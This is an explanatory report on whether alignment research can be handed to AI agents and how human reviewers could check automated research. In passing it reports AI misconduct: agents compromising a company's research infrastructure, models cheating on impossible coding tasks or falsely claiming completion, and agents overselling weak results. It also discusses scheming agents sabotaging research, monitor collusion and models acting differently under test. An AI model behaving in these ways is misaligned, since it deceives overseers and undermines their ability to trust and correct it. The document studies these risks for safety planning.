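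Without a score, it is harder to judge whether the evidence answers the question. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, one question per agent. The agents had six days, $3,000 of model usage and additional money for processors. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would a submission to a top conference. They rejected both, rating them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall.

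The agents did all the engineering without help and proposed directions similar to those the human researchers had taken. But they then ruled out their best ideas based on tests with small or artificial datasets, and presented these weak negative results as real findings. When AI reviewers criticised their drafts, often for the same reasons the human reviewers later gave, the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing the research. Both stopped after spending less than half of the model budget. A repeat of one project using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly all the same problems.

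The two agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model Chen and colleagues used. When Opus 4.8 had a score to improve, it found methods within hours that beat experienced researchers' proposals, but without a score it could not tell in six days that its answer was inadequate. The tasks also differed in other ways, since a conference paper has to be original and well written, but the contrast suggests that the score substituted for much of the judgement a trained researcher would otherwise have to provide.

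Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) also acknowledge in their summary of the study, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, that they are known for a particular position on self-improving AI. A reader of the summary pointed out that some failures, such as poor use of time and money, may come from the software that organises the agent's work rather than the model. The model is also no longer the best available. On *TasteVal*, Opus 5.5 is about 2.7 times as efficient as Opus 4.8, so a newer agent might do considerably better.

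### Choosing the problem

People chose the problem in all of these experiments. Chen and colleagues picked the ten failures, and the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested received a research question from its original authors. Jaffe and Sherburn count choosing problems as part of research taste but say they did not measure it. If AI improves more slowly at choosing problems than at choosing experiments, their doubling time overstates how fast its research taste as a whole is improving.

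The evidence from inside AI companies is indirect because it mostly shows how researchers use agents, not what the agents could do if asked. According to OpenAI's September report, high-level planning still made up a minimal share of what agents wrote, and people set the company's research priorities. Researchers may want to choose the problems themselves, or may not trust the agents' choices. Still, people interviewed for the November report criticised the agents' research judgement.

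People may be losing their advantage in ideas. The interviewees discussed ideas behind OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model and credited them to people, but they said the company's coding agent had helped produce important insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage.

These ideas were about making AI more capable. In alignment, a good choice of problem may depend on which failures will matter in systems that don't exist yet. It could take years to find out whether a person or an AI chose well, so this ability will be hard to measure.

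### Deciding whether a system is safe

An agent can improve a model's audit score without knowing whether the model is safe enough to release. The released version of Opus 4.8 scored 72% on the audit that Sonnet 5 was trying to improve scores on, but the score alone isn't enough to tell whether 72% is safe enough. Somebody has to judge which dangers the audit missed, how the model might behave outside the test, and how much risk is acceptable.

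None of these experiments tested how well AI makes that judgement. At OpenAI, people still decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. In July 2026 the company discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down the service it used for training, restored it with tighter restrictions and paused one type of training for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release.

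## What is the case for leaving the work to later AI?

AI agents already run many experiments more cheaply than people do, and they are getting better at choosing them. If this continues, AI may soon do in days what takes a new researcher a year. A person who spends that year on the problem now would gain only an earlier answer, which is valuable only if somebody needs it early. Some people conclude that the field should postpone part of its research. Others go further and doubt that it should still be training newcomers.

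### Postponing questions until AI can answer them

*Which questions can't we punt?*, a post by researchers at Forethought, argues for punting (postponing) work in AI strategy, the study of how AI may change the world and what people should do about it. Strategy has more open questions than people to work on them, and the researchers expect AI to increase research capacity enormously. Once capacity is 100 times today's level, anything a present-day researcher could have added will look tiny, unless somebody needed it before then.

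The authors therefore want human researchers to work "just in time", by finding out which decisions people will face before AI takes over most of the research and what they will need to know to make them well. They guess that this early period will end in about five years, with a range of 1.5 to 15 years. The estimate includes a month or two for the new capacity to produce results.

Their list of timely questions includes whether AI might seek power before it is superintelligent, which checks on political power will stop working once AI does much of society's work, and which early choices will be hard to reverse. They would postpone working out how to divide up galaxies, or what goals a misaligned AI would need to have to accept a deal instead of sabotaging its developers. On late-stage topics like these, they would assume that even an important and neglected question can wait unless there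 is a specific reason to think it can't.

This argument goes further than Ord's point about nearsightedness, because later researchers will see the problem more clearly and there will also be vastly more research labor available. The same reasoning will still apply in the middle of an intelligence explosion. Waiting another month will always bring more and better labor, so only a deadline gives anyone a reason to stop waiting.

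Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes some exceptions to leaving work for later AI. It favors a brief first analysis even of questions that can wait, in case the judgment about timing is wrong. It also favors working on basic concepts now, because AI may learn to do research within existing concepts before it can invent better ones. Its examples of preparation that can't wait are spreading data centers and the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and building AI tools for collective decisions early enough for people to be using them widely when progress accelerates.

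One reader wondered whether this argument means Forethought should stop doing strategy research and focus entirely on handing it over to AI successfully. The same reader suggested a reason to continue, which is that people who have done some of the work know what good work looks like. That makes the work easier to automate, just as it is easier to hire for a job you know how to do.

### Does the argument hold for technical alignment?

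Strategy work is easy to justify postponing because, as another reader of the post pointed out, it consists almost entirely of thinking. Other kinds of preparation have delays that more thinking won't remove. Alignment research is somewhere in between. Suppose a problem needs ten years of thought and four three-month experiments that must be run one after another. AI that thinks 100 times as fast cuts the ten years to about five weeks, but the project still takes more than a year.

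Alignment also has earlier deadlines, because companies keep releasing new models and each release relies on whatever alignment methods exist by then. More importantly, people can't safely rely on an AI to judge whether it is trustworthy. A government could ask AI advisers how to divide up galaxies, but it would first need to know that the advisers weren't working against it.

The post proposes postponing much of the work that assumes superintelligence will arrive in a world otherwise like today's. It would continue research on misalignment in early systems, on making AI reliable enough for more important tasks, and on the pressures on companies that determine which kinds of AI they build. It also says early systems should speed up research without burying researchers in convincing but worthless results.

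The argument for waiting is stronger for some technical problems than for strategy, because strategy questions rarely have a score to improve, while the failures that Chen and colleagues gave their agents did. Someone planning to spend 2027 looking for a slightly better fix for a well-measured failure in a small model should probably leave it to agents. The argument is much weaker for problems that nobody can measure yet but that will affect the next few generations of models.

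### Discounting work that AI may do later

The most detailed comment on the post accepted that work is worth little if AI is certain to do 100 times as much of it in time. But nobody can be certain of that. Let p be the chance that AI does that much work before anyone needs the answer, and suppose that otherwise it adds nothing. If V is what a person's work would be worth without AI, then:

expected value of the work now = (1 − p) × V + p × V/100

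Work with a 50% chance of being overtaken by AI keeps just over half its value, and work with a 90% chance keeps about 11%. The commenter noted that one topic is quite often more than twice as good as another for a particular person, so a 50% chance often wouldn't change what that person should work on, but a 90% chance usually would.

The commenter then considered how a whole field should divide its effort, using Cotton-Barratt's assumption that the value of an extra hour is inversely proportional to the total work on the problem. Effort on equally important problems should then be proportional to the chance that AI will not do the work in time. If the chances that AI will do the work in time are 0%, 50% and 90% for three such problems, a field of 600 people starting from scratch should assign roughly 375, 187 and 38 people to them. That is considerably more work on postponable problems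 than the low-effort first analysis the authors had in mind.

The commenter was unsure how much the all-or-nothing assumption mattered, but a less extreme assumption gives a similar picture. Suppose later AI is equally likely to add 0, 3, 10 or 100 times as much work as people will have done. Human work done now would then keep 1, 1/4, 1/11 or 1/101 of its value, for an average of 34%. Nearly three-quarters of that average comes from the case where AI adds nothing, so the decision depends mostly on how likely that case is.

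One of the post's authors agreed with the mathematics but questioned how to apply it. The author suggested that a researcher could imagine a world where AI help doesn't arrive in time and ask what would be most useful there, instead of discounting the work. Such worlds look considerably worse, but the author didn't know whether an extra person could do more or less good in them. If work counted three times as much there, a problem with a 90% chance of being overtaken would keep about 30% of its value instead of 11%. People might also be able to make timely AI help more likely, and that could be the most valuable work.

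The author thought p could easily exceed 90% for some questions, because AI will eventually make many tasks so easy that somebody is bound to do them. Before the industrial revolution, for example, people could have safely predicted that there would be much more capacity to think about space before anyone reached the Moon. The commenter still thought 90% was hard to reach for most questions, because people outside the AI companies may not have access to the best tools, answers may be needed early to leave time to convince others, and AI may become good at engineering well before philosophy.

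The Moon example favors waiting because more than a century separated the industrial revolution from the first landing. In alignment, the progress that provides the research labor also creates the danger, and the labor and the danger may arrive only months apart. A figure above 90% seems reasonable for the law of distant galaxies, but not for the alignment of the systems companies will build in the next few years.

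### Newcomers who never catch up

A commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, a post by a member of Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team, made the argument against training newcomers. The commenter thought it likely that perhaps half of the people who start seriously studying or working on AI safety in the next year will "forever lag behind frontier AI systems in AI research ability", or fall below what the commenter called "intelligence escape velocity". The commenter was assuming that AI will outperform top human experts at nearly everything in 2028, and would already give lower priority to the earliest stages of recruitment.

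The argument is that a newcomer starts behind the best AI systems at many research tasks and improves over months of study. If the systems improve faster, the gap keeps growing despite the training. Experienced researchers start further ahead, so AI makes them more productive for some time before it overtakes them.

If computing power is scarce, people who are worse than AI can still be useful by doing tasks that would otherwise go undone. But alignment experiments also use computing power, so a person who chooses them less well than AI does may waste computing power that AI could have used better. This is a serious problem for anyone whose training is mainly in running experiments.

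Supporters of training often reply that newcomers will manage AI agents instead of competing with them. A defender of the prediction in the same discussion agreed that newcomers don't need five years of research experience to contribute, but expected that another agent could soon manage the agents as well as a person without some minimum understanding of AI safety. A short course in giving instructions to agents would then be of little lasting use.

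Even if the estimate of one half is right, it doesn't settle whether training is worthwhile. If programmes can't tell in advance who will keep up, they need twice as much money and mentors' time for each fellow who stays useful in research. At MATS's rates, the stipend and maximum computing budget come to about $60,000 per fellow, or about $120,000 for each one who stays useful. A funder could easily accept that, but doubling mentors' time would be harder because few experienced researchers can provide it.

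### If most of the impact comes from elsewhere

In reply to the prediction, one commenter argued that very little of what people in AI safety achieve comes from their research. The commenter said most of it comes from helping others understand what is happening with AI, what is at stake and how to reduce the risk, and another large part from building tools, for example to help countries or companies coordinate. The commenter added that capacity-building attracts very capable people who will be using AI to improve their own skills anyway.

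Of the nine people whose careers *The case for AI safety capacity building work* describes, only three work mainly as researchers. The other six are two grantmakers, the founder of a research organisation, a conference organiser, a video host and the head of MATS. The post uses a personal selection of people and doesn't present them as a representative sample, but their careers show that a fellowship or student group can lead to useful work that isn't research.

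This reply is a stronger argument for capacity-building than for training alignment researchers. The person who made it also thought that one more piece of technical alignment work was quite unlikely to make a big difference, and was glad that few recent recruits would end up at AI labs. A funder convinced by this would keep recruiting people but move money from research fellowships to programmes in policy, communication and operations.

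The prediction's defender argued that even people who eventually do something else often start by helping an experienced researcher. If they can't contribute to research, mentors gain nothing from working with them, and they miss contacts and opportunities that would have helped their careers. The defender accepted that this is much less of a problem in policy and communication.

Asya Bergal, who wrote the post, was asked in the comments whether short timelines should favor direct work over capacity-building. She thought short timelines somewhat weakened the case for programmes aimed at school pupils. She had often seen others, including some university students, go from first getting involved to doing useful work in under a year. That answers the worry about slow training, but AI could still overtake people soon after they become useful.

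Some readers gave a different reason not to train more people. Trainees might go on to make AI more capable, which would bring danger closer and leave less time for safety research by people or AI. A defender of MATS answered with made-up numbers. If 10,000 people work on capabilities and 1,000 on safety, a programme that adds 500 to each side changes the ratio from 10:1 to 7:1. According to another comment, about eight MATS alumni work in safety for every one in capabilities, which is far better than the even split in that example. Still, a better ratio isn't enough if the extra capabilities researchers bring dangerous AI closer faster than the extra safety researchers reduce the risk.

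### Will AI speed up safety research in time?

Waiting for AI labor is much more dangerous if AI speeds up capabilities research first. Jan Wehner spent about a week forecasting the order in which AI will make different kinds of research ten times as fast. He concluded that most capabilities research will reach that point before most safety research does.

Wehner scored ten research areas from 1 to 10 on seven factors, with higher scores meaning the work is easier to speed up. The scores combine his own judgement with ratings from three AI systems. He gave the most weight to two factors, how clearly researchers can tell whether they have succeeded and how much progress depends on labor rather than computing power. The others were task length, the need for creativity, the amount of available data, the risk that a scheming AI sabotages the work, and companies' incentives.

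| Research area | Type | Clear feedback | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software that lets models act as agents | Capabilities | 7.5 | 7.4 |
| Cheaper training and use of models | Capabilities | 9.1 | 7.1 |
| Creating and selecting training data | Capabilities | 6.0 | 6.2 |
| Training after the initial stage | Capabilities | 7.4 | 6.2 |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | Safety | 3.6 | 5.9 |
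| AI control (limiting what an untrusted AI can do) | Safety | 4.4 | 5.8 |
| Interpretability | Safety | 3.9 | 5.5 |
| Better methods for initial training | Capabilities | 7.5 | 5.4 |
| Scalable oversight (supervising AI with AI's help) | Safety | 3.9 | 4.8 |
| Alignment theory | Safety | 1.4 | 4.0 |

Wehner's scores average 6.4 for capabilities research and 5.2 for safety research. Almost all of the difference comes from feedback, so Wehner's forecast rests mainly on the judgement that success is harder to recognise in safety research. Without the feedback scores, the averages are about 6.0 and 5.9. Safety research scores lower on creativity, incentives and scheming, but this is nearly offset because it depends less on computing power.

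Chen and colleagues' benchmarks show that some safety problems can be given clearer feedback. The progress in mathematics that changed Patel's forecast also suggests that alignment theory's score is too low for the parts researchers can state as theorems. Neither helps much with deciding which theorem or benchmark would show whether a real system is safe.

A commenter whom Wehner considered better informed on the point thought Wehner had underestimated how hard it is to speed up capabilities research. Once AI can do tasks that take a week, it may take weeks to find out whether a new version does them better, unless developers find a quicker measure. Safety researchers have never been able to run their most natural test, giving an AI enough power to take over and seeing whether it does, so they already depend on shorter tests, which agents may be able to run sooner. The commenter also saw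 a significant chance that early AI systems won't be scheming, although Wehner replied that removing this factor didn't change his conclusion.

The scores don't measure how long the delay between the two speed-ups might be. In one of Wehner's illustrative scenarios, capabilities research becomes ten times as fast in 2030, and alignment research does so only in 2032. In those two years, capabilities would advance as much as they would in 20 years at today's pace, while alignment would advance by little more than two years' worth. If the alignment field had postponed its research until AI could do it, it would only be starting in 2032.

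Wehner recommends preparing for automation instead of waiting for it. He wants safety researchers to build tools and benchmarks for AI agents, write detailed proposals that agents can carry out, and spend their own time on ideas and on working out what could go wrong. *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* adds that companies will automate capabilities research anyway, and that safety research is already neglected by comparison. One supporter of this approach estimated that setting up the software could take more than two years. Under both recommendations, people who can do this kind of engineering have urgent work to do, even if agents later take over the research itself.

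### A separate claim: alignment may be easy

Some people think the field needs fewer researchers because much of the problem is already solved, which is a different argument from leaving the work to AI. If alignment is easy, little work is left to postpone, and saving money to buy AI labor for it later would also be a mistake.

Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* describes two researchers who have moved towards this view. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left an AI safety job after concluding that there was "no point" in more speculative alignment work. He thinks models learn to understand human values from their training text, and that developers can learn from many small failures because no single new model will gain a decisive advantage. David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, now estimates a 5–8% chance that AI causes human extinction even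 if alignment makes no further progress, down from 40–50%.

Even a 5% risk of extinction would justify a great deal of work. Jan Leike told Transformer that researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode" because current models aren't really superhuman. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, also expect the hardest problems to come with systems well beyond human ability. Success with today's models is therefore good evidence about the next ones but much weaker evidence about later ones.

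### When waiting is right

A research question can reasonably wait for capable AI if nobody has to act on the answer before then, researchers will be able to recognise a good answer, and the work doesn't depend on a long series of slow experiments. Finding a better fix for a failure that already has good tests often meets these conditions. Finding out whether the first automated researchers are scheming fails the first condition, because people need the answer before they rely on those systems.

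The case also depends on there being a period when AI can do safety research but isn't yet too dangerous, and on companies using it for that research. Suppose a leading company could run the equivalent of 100 times today's alignment field with all its computing power. If it gives alignment 5% of that power, the share that Gan's model starts with, alignment gets only five times today's labor. Under Cotton-Barratt's assumption, a year of human research done now would then keep a sixth of its value instead of about a hundredth.

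OpenAI's Superalignment team found that it could not rely on promises of computing power. Wehner suggests that companies give a new model to safety researchers for a month before using it to improve capabilities. If AI made safety research ten times as fast, that month would produce as much research as ten months at today's pace. This could be enough for a well-defined problem whose tests are ready, but not for one that still needs years of work.

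Ending the training of newcomers is harder to justify than postponing research questions. AI would have to manage research as well as run experiments, and the people already in the field would have to be enough for whatever work remained. A mistake would also take longer to correct. An experienced researcher can return to a postponed question within weeks, but a field that has closed its fellowships must reopen them, find mentors and wait for the first new researchers to finish training.

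## What is the case for trained people to direct and check automated research?

Leaving a research problem to AI only works if somebody can tell whether the AI has solved it. Benchmarks that people had picked in advance showed whether AI had fixed the ten alignment failures that Chen and colleagues studied, but no benchmark can establish whether a new AI system is safe to release.

*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note by a member of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, suggests that alignment may have too few tasks where it is safe to try something, see what happens and adjust. A developer could use one AI to check another's alignment research, but would then need a reason to trust the checker. Until some AI has been shown to be trustworthy, that reason has to come from people, or from tests that people understand.

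### How honest agents could give false assurance

In May 2026, the same institute published *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, which examines the plan to have each generation of AI agents help people align the next. The plan could fail because an agent sabotages the research, or because nobody finds a way to align its successor, though in the second case developers would at least know they had failed. The paper concentrates on the danger that agents with no hidden aims might produce convincing research that contains serious mistakes, and that developers might then release a misaligned system they believe is safe.

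The argument depends on how easily people can judge a task. *Crisp* tasks, such as proving a theorem, have clear criteria for success, while *fuzzy* tasks lack them. People can still judge some fuzzy tasks reliably, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus. The dangerous ones are those "for which human judgement is systematically flawed".

Estimating whether an agent is safe requires several judgments. Researchers can't measure alignment directly, so they rely on honesty tests, signals inside the model and experiments on weaker models. Someone then has to judge how far a good result on an honesty test applies to a more capable agent doing real work, which lines of research deserve more resources, and whether the research as a whole is broad enough.

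Combining the results is difficult too. Suppose developers initially think an agent is as likely to be scheming as not, and then ten studies each produce a result that is three times as likely if the agent isn't scheming. If the studies are independent, the odds against scheming are about 59,000 to 1 (3^10). If all ten depend so heavily on one shared assumption that they amount to a single study, the odds are only 3 to 1, which leaves a 25% chance that the agent is scheming. The combined evidence can be this weak even if no single study contains a mistake, so a reviewer who reads them one at a time could approve all ten.

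A reply to *Automated alignment is harder than you think* compares this with the 2008 financial crisis. Analysts who priced mortgage-based investments had used data from a period when house prices only rose to estimate how often loans fail together. Their mathematics was sound, but nobody doing the calculations had an incentive to question the assumption behind them.

### Why AI's mistakes may be harder to catch

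Human researchers make such mistakes too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed, without good evidence, that light travelled through a substance called the aether. Later experiments corrected them. Alignment researchers may not get the chance to correct a mistake they discover only after a dangerous system is in use.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* gives five reasons to expect reviewers to miss more mistakes in AI-generated research than in human research. One is that developers train agents by rewarding work that human judges approve of, which removes the mistakes judges notice and leaves the ones they overlook. Another is that agents make mistakes a person would be unlikely to make. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which could give the test away to the model taking it. This is easy to fix once someone notices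 it, but reviewers may not think to look.

Agents that share weights and training data are likely to share blind spots, so agreement among a hundred copies may provide little more evidence than one copy's opinion. They also produce research much faster than people do, which pushes reviewers to hurry and gives them more hidden connections between studies to find. Finally, a method for aligning superintelligence might depend on concepts that people can't follow at all.

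These problems would grow once agents began designing the measures of success themselves. A flaw in a measure would then affect every later study that tried to score better on it.

There is good evidence that today's models make serious errors. The paper cites convincing but false mathematical proofs and agents that oversell unfinished work. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 lied about having finished in 29% of attempts. But developers could count these cases only because they caught them, and the paper accepts that many current errors are relatively easy to catch. It predicts, based on how developers train agents, that AI errors will be harder to spot than human ones, but it doesn't compare the two directly.

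One reader of *Automated alignment is harder than you think* expected the main problem to be lost productivity instead, with less danger of false confidence. People usually give less weight to work from a source they don't fully trust, and the reader thought they would treat AI research the same way. They might learn only as much from millions of AI-generated papers as from thousands of human ones.

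If that reader is right, checking is very valuable. Suppose a million unchecked papers are worth a thousand human ones, so that each is worth a thousandth of a human paper. An expert who establishes that one of them is sound then adds nearly the value of a whole human paper in the time it takes to review it.

### People can't do all the work themselves

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued that the field needs automation despite these difficulties. Once AI speeds up capabilities research, people alone may be too few and too slow to make the results safe in time. Like Leike, he wants AI that can do every intellectual part of alignment research at least as well as the best human experts.

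People might still be needed after automated research reached that level. Carlsmith distinguishes it from a "hand-off", after which people no longer contribute to the safety or quality of the research. Before a hand-off, agents could work without waiting for approval while people read the results and stepped in when they saw a problem. Reviewers wouldn't slow the research down, but they could stop only the mistakes they had time to find and knew enough to recognise.

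Some research results are harder to judge than others. When the aim is to improve a number, anyone can see whether it improved. Much alignment research is closer to ordinary science, in which experts have to interpret an experiment but can test their interpretation with another one. Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about automating both kinds of research. He worries most about *conceptual* research, such as work on overall safety strategies or on what it means for a system to be an agent, which people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing. Philosophy is evaluated in much the same way, and its disagreements tend to persist.

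Carlsmith suggests automating experimental research first and using it to improve how people judge conceptual research. For example, researchers could put subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and test whether those people can spot them with AI help. A less hopeful reply to *Can we safely automate alignment research?* argued that capabilities research can ultimately rely on objective measures such as revenue, and can recover from failure. If alignment research has only fallible human judgement to rely on, it may be inherently harder to automate.

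The essay also contains a more specific reason to train people. Alignment is a young field with few experts who can give feedback, and developers may need a lot of it to get good research out of AI. One expert's judgements could improve the work of thousands of agents. But Carlsmith notes that experts disagree about which existing alignment research is good, so it isn't obvious whose judgement the agents should learn.

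### Can agents learn to make the hard judgements?

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* complicates the case for training more reviewers. It considers selecting and training human judges more carefully, giving them better tools and having them deliberate in a structured way, but concludes that these steps are "likely to be insufficient" because human judgement is fundamentally limited. It mainly proposes ways to train agents to do the hard tasks reliably.

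One option is to train research agents on a related task that people can check, and hope that the skill carries over. For example, an agent might learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests before designing new ones. But if the existing tests measure honesty badly, the agent's new tests may too, and developers who can't judge them wouldn't find out.

Another option is scalable oversight. For example, two agents might debate whether a study is sound until their disagreement comes down to one point that a person can settle. Some of those points would still be hard enough that experts disagree. Existing methods also don't show how to combine many uncertain, related answers into a single probability.

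People would have to test these methods before relying on them, and not all the testers need to be experts. The paper suggests giving beginners problems that only experts can judge unaided, and measuring whether AI help lets the beginners reach the experts' answers. It also suggests having one team hide errors in research papers while another tries to find them with help from agents. Trainees could take part in experiments like these long before they could judge a safety assessment.

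### What people can prepare

In the 2025 post *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, an employee of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, urged the field to start preparing immediately. The post distinguishes *pipeline automation*, in which AI carries out a process that people have designed, from *research automation*, in which AI also develops the ideas. A pipeline might generate thousands of test scenarios or try every attack that experts have described on a model. The author thought AI could already run many such pipelines but was much more sceptical that it could do the research itself. Agents have since done such research on alignment failures where a score measures progress, but not on the open-ended questions that Kirgis and colleagues set.

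*Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) compares agents' choices with those in human-written papers. When given the original idea, agents agreed with the human researchers most on the aims of an experiment, and much less on its set-up, what to compare a method with and how to evaluate it. Agents did better at writing up research once they had the findings. A different choice isn't necessarily a worse one, and human starting ideas gave Chen and colleagues' agents no advantage. But choices about comparisons and evaluation determine whether an experiment can support its conclusion, so a person directing agents should check them especially carefully.

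*We should try to automate AI safety work asap* expects researchers to spend less time running projects and more time steering a fleet of agents. Like Wehner, it suggests writing down well-defined projects for agents in advance. Researchers also need measures of progress that are hard to game, because they may have to choose among thousands of proposals with little time to understand each one. For research that aims at a completely new method, they need to work out in advance how they would recognise a real improvement. In its view, interpretability researchers had struggled with that question for about five years.

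Some preparation involves building tests before a new model arrives. A developer who wants to use the model to monitor other AI systems first has to find out whether it would collude with them, hides its abilities or is seriously misaligned. If the tests are ready, the developer can start using the model for safety work soon after its release.

The author expects that AI as capable as the best human researchers will make almost all of this preparation obsolete. The preparation is meant to gain a few months or years, so that each system can help make the next one safer. That is a good reason for people who already have the skills to begin now, but a weak reason to start long training to do the same work later.

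### A thousand studies a week

Even if people must check automated research, the field may already have enough of them. If agents produced 1,000 alignment studies a week, the runs would cost about $282,000 at *TasteVal*'s average of $282 each. In a trial at the *British Medical Journal*, reviewers took a little under two hours per paper, according to *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (2016). Alignment studies may take longer to check because they come with code and data. This estimate assumes that an expert reviews ten a week, which would take about half of their working time at the journal's pace.

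Reading every study would take 100 experts, about a sixth of the technical field in 2025. The field might be able to spare that many if agents had taken over most of its experiments. At 10,000 studies a week, reading them all would take 1,000 experts, more than the entire field had in 2025.

Now suppose only 20 experts are available, 50 of the 1,000 studies contain a serious error, and an expert who reads a flawed study notices the error 60% of the time. The experts read 200 studies, of which about ten are flawed, and catch six errors. With 40 experts they would catch 12, leaving 38 undetected. By spending another $282,000 a week, a developer can double the number of studies far sooner than anyone could train 20 more experts.

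Checking a sample works much better when the errors have a common cause, such as a faulty piece of code that agents used in all 50 studies. Experts then need to notice it only once, because software can search for the other cases. If they read a random sample, the chance that they find the fault is roughly

1 − (1 − share of studies read × chance of noticing)^50

| Chance of noticing the fault in an affected study | 10 experts | 20 experts | 40 experts |
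|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 96% | 99.8% | Over 99.9% |
| 5% | 22% | 40% | 64% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Doubling the number of expert reviewers from 20 to 40 makes almost no difference if the fault is easy to see, but it helps considerably if each has only a 5% chance of noticing it. Raising that chance to 10% would help just as much, so an employer could improve its reviewers instead of hiring more. Neither will help if nobody can recognise the fault.

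Experts can also choose what to read. If the decision to release a system depends mainly on 50 studies, 20 experts have time to give each study four readers. If those readers miss errors independently, together they will catch about 97% of them, though readers with similar training may miss the same errors. Somebody also has to pick the 50 studies. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* points out that leaving this to an agent means trusting its judgement about what matters. A person who can choose the right studies is probably more valuable than several who can only review what they are given.

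### AI as a reviewer

AI can already do part of the checking. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers by changing some passages and deleting others. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93. Running the same model three times didn't reveal additional errors, so using different models appears to help more than rerunning one.

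GPT-5.5 cost about 30 cents per paper, so it could review 1,000 studies for about $300. But it made 512 comments on the ten papers. At that rate, 1,000 studies would produce about 51,000 comments, and spending one minute on each would take 853 hours, or about a week of full-time work for 21 people. Litvak didn't measure how many comments were wrong, and some may have described real flaws in the original papers.

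The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak deleted the statement that the researchers reported all their measures, and no system flagged that some might be missing. This gap is worrying for safety assessments, where the most serious flaw may be a test that nobody ran. The models date from the first half of 2026 and newer ones may do better, but alignment studies may contain errors that are harder to detect than those in psychology papers. Litvak calls checking the bottleneck and considers it essential to train scientists who know their subject, think critically and work well with AI.

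Better tools could help trained people check more research. A reader of *Automated alignment is harder than you think* has been building an interface in which agents state their hypothesis in advance and provide a one-click script to repeat the experiment. The interface also lists the data that studies share, so a researcher who finds a fault in one data set can discount every study that used it. The reader considered adding a second agent to try to disprove the result. They haven't yet found a version of the interface worth using instead of their usual way of working with agents.

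### Can a newcomer become a checker in time?

How long training takes depends on what the person will check. Someone with engineering skills could probably learn within months to rerun an experiment and look for test questions in the training data. Judging whether the experiment answers its research question takes more experience. The reviewers who rejected the agents' papers in Kirgis and colleagues' study had already researched the same questions. Deciding whether a body of evidence justifies releasing a system is harder still, and even senior researchers have had little practice doing this with highly capable AI.

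A short course in reviewing probably won't be enough. In the *British Medical Journal* trial, trained reviewers at first found significantly more major errors than untrained ones, but the benefit was no longer apparent six months later, according to a summary on a website run by ASAPbio, a nonprofit that works on scientific publishing. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* combined four trials with 616 reviewers and found that training had no effect on review quality, though results varied widely between trials. Cochrane, which assesses medical evidence, reviewed ten studies and concluded that training may slightly improve how well reviewers detect errors. These trials tested brief training for people who mostly reviewed for journals already, so they are poor evidence about the effect of spending years on research.

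If becoming a research lead takes five years, as Gleave and colleagues estimated, someone who starts in early 2027 will be ready in 2032. If agents take over most alignment research in 2028, the people who judge the hardest results will be those who are already experienced or well into their training. Experience may also help people get more out of AI, as it seems to help senior engineers with coding tools.

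Newcomers could still be useful earlier by saving experts time. If trainees halved the time an expert needs for each study by rerunning the code, listing the assumptions and marking the doubtful steps, 20 experts could review 400 studies a week, as many as 40 could without help. Someone with about a year of training could realistically do this job, but AI may soon be able to do most of it too, so trainees would have to learn to make the expert's judgements in the meantime.

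### When more experts don't help

New researchers who learn from the same mentors may also learn to overlook the same problems. In that case, training more of them would add reviewers without making the field much more likely to find the errors it misses.

People from other fields may notice different problems. The reader who brought up the financial crisis also described aircraft that flew into the ground in the 1980s and 1990s while their autopilots worked exactly as specified. Engineers had been checking whether the automation met its specification. It took human-factors researchers, who study how people use machines, to introduce concepts such as mode confusion, where a pilot misunderstands what the automation is doing.

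Another reader of *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, who works on testing AI that controls physical machines, thought methods from that field could make one part of the problem easier to supervise. Engineers there check which relevant situations their tests have covered and search for kinds of situation that nobody thought to include. The reader didn't think these methods could show whether a test is relevant to alignment, and expected the hardest cases to be systems that behave differently because someone is testing them.

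## How soon do fellows and new hires become useful, and whom do employers want?

A fellow who starts in January 2027 may have only a year or two before AI can do much of what the fellowship teaches. Supporters of short programmes think that is long enough, because they have often seen newcomers do useful work in under a year. Whether this is typical depends partly on when you start counting.

Marius Hobbhahn, whose career Asya Bergal describes in her case for capacity-building, founded Apollo Research very soon after taking part in MATS in early 2023. He had started much earlier, though. Someone gave him a book about superintelligence in his first week of university in 2015, and he then studied cognitive science, computer science and machine learning to prepare for safety work. Max Nadeau's route was much shorter. As a student, he got three weeks to learn the material for a machine-learning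 bootcamp he was going to help teach. He expected to stay three days but stayed six weeks, and ended up with an internship at Redwood Research. A fellowship can work well for both kinds of person, but only Nadeau's case suggests that a near-beginner can become useful within months.

### What people say influenced them

Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team ran two similar surveys, in 2020 and 2023, to find out whether its grants had affected people's careers. Each time it surveyed a few hundred people who were working on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to do so. Respondents included employees of AI labs, staff at technical, policy and capacity-building organisations, and promising people early in their careers.

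Respondents were asked to name the four most important influences on their career path. They had no list to choose from, and some gave answers like "my partner" or "inherent curiosity". In 2023, 60% of respondents named at least one programme or organisation that the team was funding. A quarter named a university group, 20% named 80,000 Hours and 12% named an effective altruism conference.

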